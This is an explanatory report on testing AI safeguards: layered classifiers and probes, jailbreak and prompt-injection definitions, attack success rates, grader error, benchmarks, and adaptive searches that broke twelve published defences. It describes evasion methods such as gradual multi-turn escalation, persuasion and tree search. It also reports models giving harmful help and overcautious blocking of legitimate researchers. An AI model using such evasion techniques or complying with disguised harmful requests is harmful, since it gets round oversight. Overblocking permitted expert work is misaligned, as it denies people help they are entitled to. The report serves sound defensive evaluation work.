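# Testing whether AI safeguards hold up against jailbreaks, modification and time

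## Safeguards, attackers and what a test measures

An AI safeguard, also called a mitigation by developers, is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on their own. Developers worry most about help with biological and chemical weapons and with breaking into computer systems.

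Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is difficult because most of it is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement about one of the company's models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, removing all such material from the training data would severely degrade models for medicine and security work. Developers therefore tend to train a capable model and then add barriers to stop people from abusing its capabilities. Evaluators test those barriers by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission.

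### One request on its way through a system

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the model plus the interface, safety filters and setting for use that a company adds. Many safeguards are part of the system, so testing the model alone leaves them out.

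Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a chatbot how to scale up production of a toxin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, describes the barriers this request would meet.

Some safeguards depend on the account and are in place before the user types anything. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive help with biology and cybersecurity for people and organisations it has vetted. It can also switch the model to a stricter setting, which refuses more requests, for accounts it rates as higher risk.

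The next safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one checks only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower one reasons about the text, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system in which an input classifier reads the question and an output classifier rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.

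The model may also decline. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse such requests, including disguised ones, and in the company's own biology tests the model on its own responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones. But as the Frontier Model Forum explains, refusal training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so an unusual prompt can still draw out the answer.

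If the model does start to answer, a probe may catch it. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces each word, and a probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. When Astra's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to decide whether to block it or let it continue. Probes need little extra computing because the model has already produced the activations, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing time without the user noticing.

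OpenAI can still act against a user after an answer slips through its safeguards. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them. Companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that a ban applies to one person rather than to everyone who uses the product. These measures can't take back an answer already given, but they work against attackers who have to keep returning. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI assumes that most attackers would have to, because they would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

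Developers combine these layers because each one misses some attacks. The combination helps more when the layers miss different attacks. If refusal training and a classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. If an attacker found a disguise that worked on both, that rate could rise to one in ten or higher. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce such shared failures, but only a test of the whole system can show how well the separation worked.

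### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

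Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. They base these conditions on what a non-expert would need. Someone who cannot check the chemistry needs answers that are right nearly every time. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the help has to cover almost all of them, and it has to be detailed because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure. OpenAI uses a looser definition, in which a universal jailbreak succeeds across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. "No universal jailbreak found" can therefore mean different things in two companies' documents.

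OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's predecessors, explains why testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one has to work harder and gets worse results. This argument is persuasive for long operations but less so where a single answer would supply the one missing step, and OpenAI's later threat model for Astra does track such task-specific failures. That threat model also includes people who need no jailbreak because they split a forbidden project into individually permissible pieces and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

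In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for a user, who is usually the victim. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" for cases where a user tries to override the instructions of the company running the product, which is close to jailbreaking.

The two problems need separate tests. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a document, and be harmful because a stranger wrote it. A classifier that looks for dangerous subject matter would miss such an instruction. Astra withstood 99.79% of automated indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, but that figure doesn't measure how the model responds to a user who wants help with a toxin.

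### Who attacks, and with what access

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. A safeguard that stops a casual attacker may be useless against an intelligence service.

A test can represent very different attackers. A curious novice types a forbidden question, tries a trick from the internet and gives up. A determined amateur will try hundreds of variations over several weeks, but cannot tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. An expert with a budget knows the field, can automate the attack and may lack only one piece of the necessary information. OpenAI's threat models cover a similar range, which in biology runs from a novice pursuing a known pathogen to an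 expert pursuing a new one. For GPT-5.6, the cyber threat model ranged from moderately skilled individuals who attack poorly defended targets to mid-tier nation states.

Anthropic notes in its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that skill in a subject is separate from skill at jailbreaking. A good virologist, for example, may be bad at prompting. Jailbreaking skill also spreads more easily, because novices can copy a working technique once someone publishes it.

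The attacker's access matters at least as much as skill. An attacker can use an ordinary chat window or the application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests directly. Some developers also let users fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on new examples. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

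| Access | What the attacker can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type requests by hand | Every layer, including bans |
| API | Send requests by software, in large numbers | Most layers, though it is harder to single out one person behind a shared product |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on chosen examples | Screening of the examples, classifiers around the model, account review |
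| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on private hardware | Whatever the training left in the model, until the attacker removes it |

Refusal training offers little protection in the last two rows. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. Classifiers and bans still work after fine-tuning because they run on the developer's machines, but an attacker who has the weights can avoid them by running the model elsewhere.

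Testers often have more access than the attackers they represent. Hurel and colleagues call access black-box when the tester sees only the model's outputs, grey-box when the tester also sees some of the internals, and white-box when the tester has the weights, training data and documentation. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that the risk estimate errs on the side of caution. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, it could read the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours.

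Those hours don't measure how long a criminal would need, since a criminal sees little more than a refusal. The finding is still not reassuring, because real attackers have no deadline, and although OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

### Three quantities

Most tests measure at least one of three things: how often attacks succeed, how much effort a successful attack takes, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

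The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the model gives the forbidden help. In Anthropic's tests, its first-generation classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%. What counts as success depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer amounts to harmful help. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 4.4% per attempt, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests succeed right away and others never do, so evaluators have to measure how the chance of success changes with *n*. OpenAI does this for Astra by counting the model as successful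 only if it withstands all *n* attacks.

Effort can mean hours of skilled work, number of attempts, computing power or money. It is arguably the most important of the three, because developers do not expect to stop every attack. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them take considerable time to find. Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts on its second-generation classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A result like that gives a minimum effort for those testers using those methods, and somebody with a new idea may need far less.

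The third quantity is false refusals, or false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's first classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, and the second generation refused 0.05% of them. Per million harmless requests, that is 3,800 extra refusals for the first generation and 500 refusals for the second.

A safeguard can easily do well on one of these measures if the others are ignored. A classifier gives each text a score and blocks everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and about two months later cut biology-related blocks by about 85% with a retrained classifier. The company said that the new version still generally triggered on harmful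 content, but it gave no figure for this. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested both harmful and harmless requests for OpenAI. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they let through 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

An average false refusal rate can hide much higher rates among small groups of users. A rate of 0.05% over all traffic can still leave a virologist unable to use the product, because few users ask about virology.

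A safeguard can detect most attacks in a test and still be quick to break. On a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The AI Security Institute's testers still needed only hours to build cyber jailbreaks that got past the safeguards, because an attacker can keep searching for cases that a detector misses and then reuse them.

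### Capability and protection

Under their safety frameworks, the large developers first assess whether a model is capable enough of harm to need safeguards. They then assess separately whether the safeguards are good enough at keeping that capability from users.

The same model can score very differently under different safeguards. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to create proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate that a software flaw is usable. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards.

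A model may score low on dangerous tasks because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it refuses to, and a jailbreak can overcome only the refusal. A sound capability test therefore removes or relaxes the safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports Astra's exploit results with Daybreak Blue access.

A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed, but the attacker's gain depends on uplift, which is how much more they can do with the model than with the tools they already have. The jailbreak itself can reduce that gain by making the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics, some jailbreaking methods lowered the score of Anthropic's model from 74% to as little as 32%. An attacker who uses such a method gets a much weaker model than the one the developer assessed, and a test that records only whether the model refused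 won't detect this loss of capability.

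## Benchmarks built from fixed sets of attacks

The cheapest way to test a safeguard is to attack it with a prepared list of prompts and count how many work. Evaluators collect harmful requests, such as a request for working ransomware, and apply well-known types of attack, such as role-play or disguised text, to every request. A program sends the resulting prompts to the model and saves the answers. A grader, usually another language model, marks the answers that give harmful help, and their share of the total is the attack success rate. Evaluators can run the same prompts on dozens of models and again on every new version.

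HarmBench, a well-known benchmark, has 400 harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry for the benchmark, distinguishes two ways of running it. In the original, evaluators apply 16 attack methods to the requests and grade the answers with a purpose-built classifier. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses the same requests without any attack, and a different classifier. A model could therefore do well on the leaderboard and badly on the original, and both results would be called HarmBench results.

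Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often have this kind of problem. They compare it to a drug trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. They argue that two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. Counting repeated tries differently or using an inaccurate grader can make the comparison invalid.

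### Attempts and requests

Suppose evaluators make *k* attempts at each of *N* requests. The attack success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by *kN*. The rate per request is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. It is always at least as high as the rate per attempt and can be far higher.

Suppose each try against one model has an independent 1% chance of success. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, an attacker who tries each request 100 times would get help with 63% of requests. Now suppose a second model always helps with 1% of requests and never with the rest. The success rate per try is again 1%, but the attacker would still get help with only 1% of requests after 100 tries. A benchmark that tries each request once would give both models the same score.

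Real models lie between these extremes. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published both kinds of rate for 15 open-weight models working as agents in an environment cut off from the internet. The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says Arena took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. The requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, and with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If every request had the same independent chance of success, 44.2% per run would have become about 95% over five runs. The actual figure of 68.3% means that the model was fairly consistent, helping with some requests nearly every time and refusing others nearly every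 time.

A success rate for single attempts can't show which of these patterns a model follows. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%. A rate of 1.4% could mean that anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of requests succeed within 100 tries each, depending on how unevenly the successes are spread across requests.

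Sampling settings also affect measured success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts many times at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of success rates among prompts changed a great deal. That spread determines how much an attacker gains by trying again, so two teams using different temperatures could agree on the success rate for one try and disagree widely on the rate for fifty.

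Some older headline figures come from repeated tries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an early set of tests in May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the four models it attacked gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same attacks five times. The researchers used HarmBench requests and a set of their own, and graded the answers with an automated grader and human experts. If the five tries were independent, a success rate of 37% per try would be enough to reach 90%. The models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

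### When the grader is wrong

The grader also makes mistakes, and these matter most when the safeguards are good. Suppose an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the grader catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 2% of the other answers. In 10,000 attempts, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 failures. The measured success rate would be 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and over two thirds of the flagged answers would be false positives.

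If *t* is the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is *r* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*). Evaluators who know *s* and *f* can calculate the true rate as *t* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). This correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *f*, which require people to label a sample of answers by hand.

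Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If the same grader checks 100 tries at a request and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. A test that counts a request as broken after a single flagged answer could therefore report 87% of requests as broken for a model that never complied with any of them.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how well they resist jailbreaks, checks its automated grading against 600 human-labelled answers. The grading system, which combines three graders, agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. At those error rates, a true jailbreak rate of 1% would be measured as 3.0%, and a true rate of 50% as 39%. The grading makes models with true rates below about 9% look weaker than they are and models above that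 look stronger, so the scores understate the difference between good and bad safeguards.

Errors also vary by subject. The same system missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. Ignoring false alarms, a model that was actually jailbroken 30% of the time in both areas would appear to be jailbroken 20% of the time in biology and 27% in cybersecurity, so its biology safeguards would wrongly seem better.

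Papers often report a grader's precision instead, meaning the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Precision depends heavily on how much of the sample is harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person relabelled 618 answers, mostly ones on which the automated grader had been divided or had given no verdict. Judged against those labels, the grader had a precision of 85% and caught 69% of the harmful answers. But the annotator considered 494 of the 618 answers harmful, which left few chances for a false alarm, and the grader flagged 60 of the 124 harmless ones. The grader presumably does better on ordinary answers, since these were mostly hard cases, but its precision on this sample is still a poor guide to its precision on a model that rarely gives harmful answers. The grader missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged harmless ones, and using the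 annotator's labels raised the measured attack success by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

Some disagreements are about definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six graders and uses human labels with three levels: failed, partially successful and successful. Its two-way comparison counts partial successes as successes, so a team that counted only complete help would get a lower success rate from the same answers. Graders that produce a score also need a cut-off, which for one of them, JADES, is 0.25.

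### Three Anthropic models under automated attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests fall into ten categories, including hate speech, copyright, cybersecurity and child safety. No category is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. Franco's software, HackAgent, reached the models through an API and used an open-weight model that does not refuse requests to write the attacks.

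The study used four families of attack. The simplest applies one of six fixed disguises to the text. Persuasion rewrites the request once to make it sound more sympathetic, without feedback from the target. Iterative refinement revises the prompt in response to the target's refusal, while tree search develops several rewrites at once and continues with the most promising. Both methods use a fixed list of requests but adapt the prompts to the target.

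Franco graded the answers in two stages. A scorer flagged likely successes during the attack, and five judge models, each from a different company, then examined the flagged answers. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed. The table gives the resulting success rates per attempt.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
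| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of pooled attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

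The fixed disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. Because each request was sent under six disguises, the success rate per request could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.0%, depending on how often several disguises worked on the same request. The study counts a whole tree search as one attempt, even though it sends several prompts. This difference in counting explains part of the gap between the disguises' 0.17% and tree search's 8.52%, but even at 1.0% the disguises would be a much weaker attack.

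Four of the five judges rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of the 6,840 flagged answers as harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% as harmful. As a result, most successes needed all four other judges to agree. The ranking of the models also depends on how many judges must agree. If one judge's vote were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest pooled rate, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1 would be clearly worse, at 4.11% against 1.37% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did best under every rule.

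The panel could remove false alarms but could not recover successes that the first scorer had missed, so Franco treats the rates as lower bounds. They may not be lower bounds for a finished product, because the study did not model system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which could stop some of the same attacks.

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it left more attempts unanswered and partly because it resisted some attacks better when it did answer. It returned nothing to 43.9% of the pooled attempts, and an empty answer cannot be harmful. Among answered attempts, tree search worked about equally well on both models, so Franco concludes that under this attack Fable 5 mostly benefited from declining more often. From a user's point of view, that is still protection, since an attacker who gets no answer gains nothing. The comparison of answered attempts is also imperfect,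 because the two models answered different prompts. The difference is clearer under persuasion, where Fable 5 was jailbroken much less often even when it answered.

The rise in persuasion from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1 may not all reflect a weaker target, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible and its size uncertain, partly because the gap was so much larger for persuasion than for tree search. That argument is weaker than it looks, because persuasion gets only one try and so may depend more on how well the attacker model writes. Franco has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

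The averages also don't show which types of request each model fails on. On cybersecurity requests, the pooled rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks would therefore prefer Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5.1 has the worse overall score. On requests for help with psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1's safeguards failed 45.6% of the time. *Proprietary Problems*, a report on 15 models by the networking and security company Cisco, recommends a similar breakdown by type of attack for every model release.

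### Harmless requests, longer conversations and persuasion

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in Franco's study. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index that avoids this by including harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones. The company, which compares AI models, released the index on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that applies common jailbreaking techniques. The final score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals.

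The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so evaluators rarely have to argue about whether a refusal was right. But it leaves out much of the dual-use work in biology and security where false refusals do the most damage.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup is meant to reflect what a motivated attacker could do with each. A proprietary model may therefore score well on the index because of a filter around it, so the score doesn't show whether its training made it more resistant than an open-weight model.

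In its 2025 draft jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests each model twice, once with plain harmful requests and once with the same kinds of request under attack. It calls the drop in the share of safe answers the "Resilience Gap". The text version used 1,200 prompts in 12 areas of harm. Of 39 models, 35 got lower grades under attack, and the average drop was 19.81 percentage points. Five models that also accept images dropped 25.27 points on average.

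Subtracting the safety score under attack from the score without an attack removes some of the grader's error. MLCommons reports that its grader has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe answers, a model that gave only safe answers would score about 70%. The false alarms cancel out in the subtraction if the grader makes them equally often with and without an attack. The measured drop is still too small, because the grader flags 82.9% of unsafe answers but also 29.7% of safe ones. It equals the true drop multiplied by the difference between those rates, 0.532, so a measured drop of 20 points would correspond to a true drop of about 38. But jailbreaks produce unusual answers, on which the grader may well make different mistakes. MLCommons considered the error rates too high for important decisions.

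The MLCommons draft also tested only single messages in English, so it would miss weaknesses that users can exploit by following up. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which Cisco's researchers held conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By approaching the subject gradually, they got information about biological weapons from all three within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

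The 88% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe the typical model or attack. Information about biological weapons also doesn't necessarily help anyone make one, since much of it is in textbooks. The finding is more worrying because it implies that an attacker needs no technical knowledge, only the ability to hold a short conversation. Constantin also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A safeguard can evidently be too strict with experts and still fail to stop someone who approaches the subject slowly.

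Ordinary persuasion is similarly easy to use. Lennart Meincke and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether tactics that influence people also make models comply with objectionable requests. The team, which included Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for research on persuasion, tested models from three leading AI companies, among them OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques," Meincke told Penn Today in July 2026 (*How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*).

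Franco's results suggest that this weakness varies greatly between models. With the same attacker, the persuasion attack worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 3.00% of those to Opus 4.8. The Wharton study is better evidence that people without technical skills can use such tactics than that any particular model is unsafe. It tested GPT-5 mini, a small, older model, on objectionable requests, which are a much broader class than requests for help with weapons.

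### Known attacks and useless answers

Developers can train a model on the attacks in a public benchmark, or on similar ones, which can raise its score even if a new attack would work as well as before. The near-total failure of fixed disguises in Franco's study is consistent with this, since the techniques had been public for years. That failure is progress against attackers who copy old tricks from the internet, but it is little evidence of how well models resist attackers who invent new ones or adapt their attack to the defence. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks the HELM version of HarmBench as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the better models from one another.

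Gray Swan keeps its test items private to slow their spread into training data, and takes attacks from public contests in which people compete to break models. MLCommons also withholds its attack prompts, mainly to prevent misuse. This secrecy means outsiders cannot check whether the requests are realistic or the grading is fair. New items also make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, because a higher attack success rate may mean a weaker model or better attacks.

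Most benchmarks start each request in a fresh conversation, so they also can't detect safeguards that weaken over a long and otherwise ordinary exchange.

A response correctly graded as a successful attack may still be of little use to an attacker. It can sound cooperative but offer only generalities, or give detailed instructions that would fail in a laboratory. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a grading method that tests whether the original question can be reconstructed from the response. This helps detect vague answers, but an incorrect protocol would pass as easily as a correct one. Franco's panel of five language models has the same limitation, because their agreement that an answer looks dangerous does not establish that the procedure works. Franco did not have people check the results at scale.

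Graders can make the opposite mistake with answers that sound like refusals. When Franco read a sample of unanimous successes by hand, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. A grader that looked only at the first few lines would have marked those answers as safe.

For agents, the grader has to examine actions as well as the full text. According to 凤凰网科技, in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first responded in words. In Arena's offline environment, the grader could not observe what the agent's actions would have done to a real victim.

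## Automated attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. Benchmark prompts often predate the safeguard, whereas a real attacker can watch how it responds and then decide what to try next. A defence that stops every known attack may therefore still be weak.

Researchers learned the importance of adaptive attacks from work on images. In the early 2010s they found that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and many teams then published defences. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke these defences, including ones from top conferences. In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images didn't work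 well, but training did help when researchers kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it trained.

An algorithm that used little computing power could find attacks on image models better than any person could. Text is harder to search because changing one word can change a model's response unpredictably, and automated attacks on language models have been slow and have needed a lot of computing power. Many researchers therefore went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old prompts, or with generic attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image researchers tested defences a decade earlier.

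### Twelve published defences, tested again

A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences add protective text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95%. The third, RPO, which uses an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.

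Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, it succeeded every time.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that screen text for attacks. The search got past PIGuard 71% of the time and past each of the others at least 90% of the time.

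The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the new attack redirected the main model about as well as it would have with no defence in place. MELON runs the model twice with different instructions and compares its actions. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with a full description, so keeping the design secret gave only modest protection.

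Ten of the 12 retests measured prompt injection, and only the retests of RPO and Circuit Breakers measured jailbreaks. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how to test defences than about how well current chatbots resist a user who wants help with a weapon. Most of the filters were also small classifiers, unlike the layered systems that OpenAI and Anthropic now use.

The table gives the prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no added defence and with seven of the defences. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

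| Defence | Success of a known attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
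| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard would have had perfect scores in a test with the known attack. PIGuard gave some protection against the search, reducing its success rate by 29 percentage points and more than tripling the number of queries it needed. But with PIGuard, the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting did not make the system less useful, but the attacker needed only one more query.

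The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show even more clearly that testing with a fixed attack can mislead. The known attack never worked on this model, even with no added defence, so any defence would have appeared completely effective. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI.

Fixed attacks can also hide differences between models. In Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates for single messages, at 2.19% and 2.74%. When the attack continued over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. But three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages, so a more elaborate attack isn't always stronger.

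Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because the search had one run per scenario while up to several hundred people made separate attempts. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and models have improved a great deal since, so the results may understate what an automated search can do now.

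### How a search works and what to settle beforehand

All of these attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes prompts, tests them on the system, scores the results and uses the best prompts to write the next batch. In automated versions, another language model usually writes the prompts. The scores have to show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. If nearly every attempt fails and the only feedback is "failed", the search is little better than guessing.

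The result depends heavily on what information the evaluator makes available to the search. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they gave the search each filter's confidence score, which ordinary users do not normally get. This access is suitable for testing whether a defence holds against a well-resourced attacker, but not for estimating how long an outsider would take to break it.

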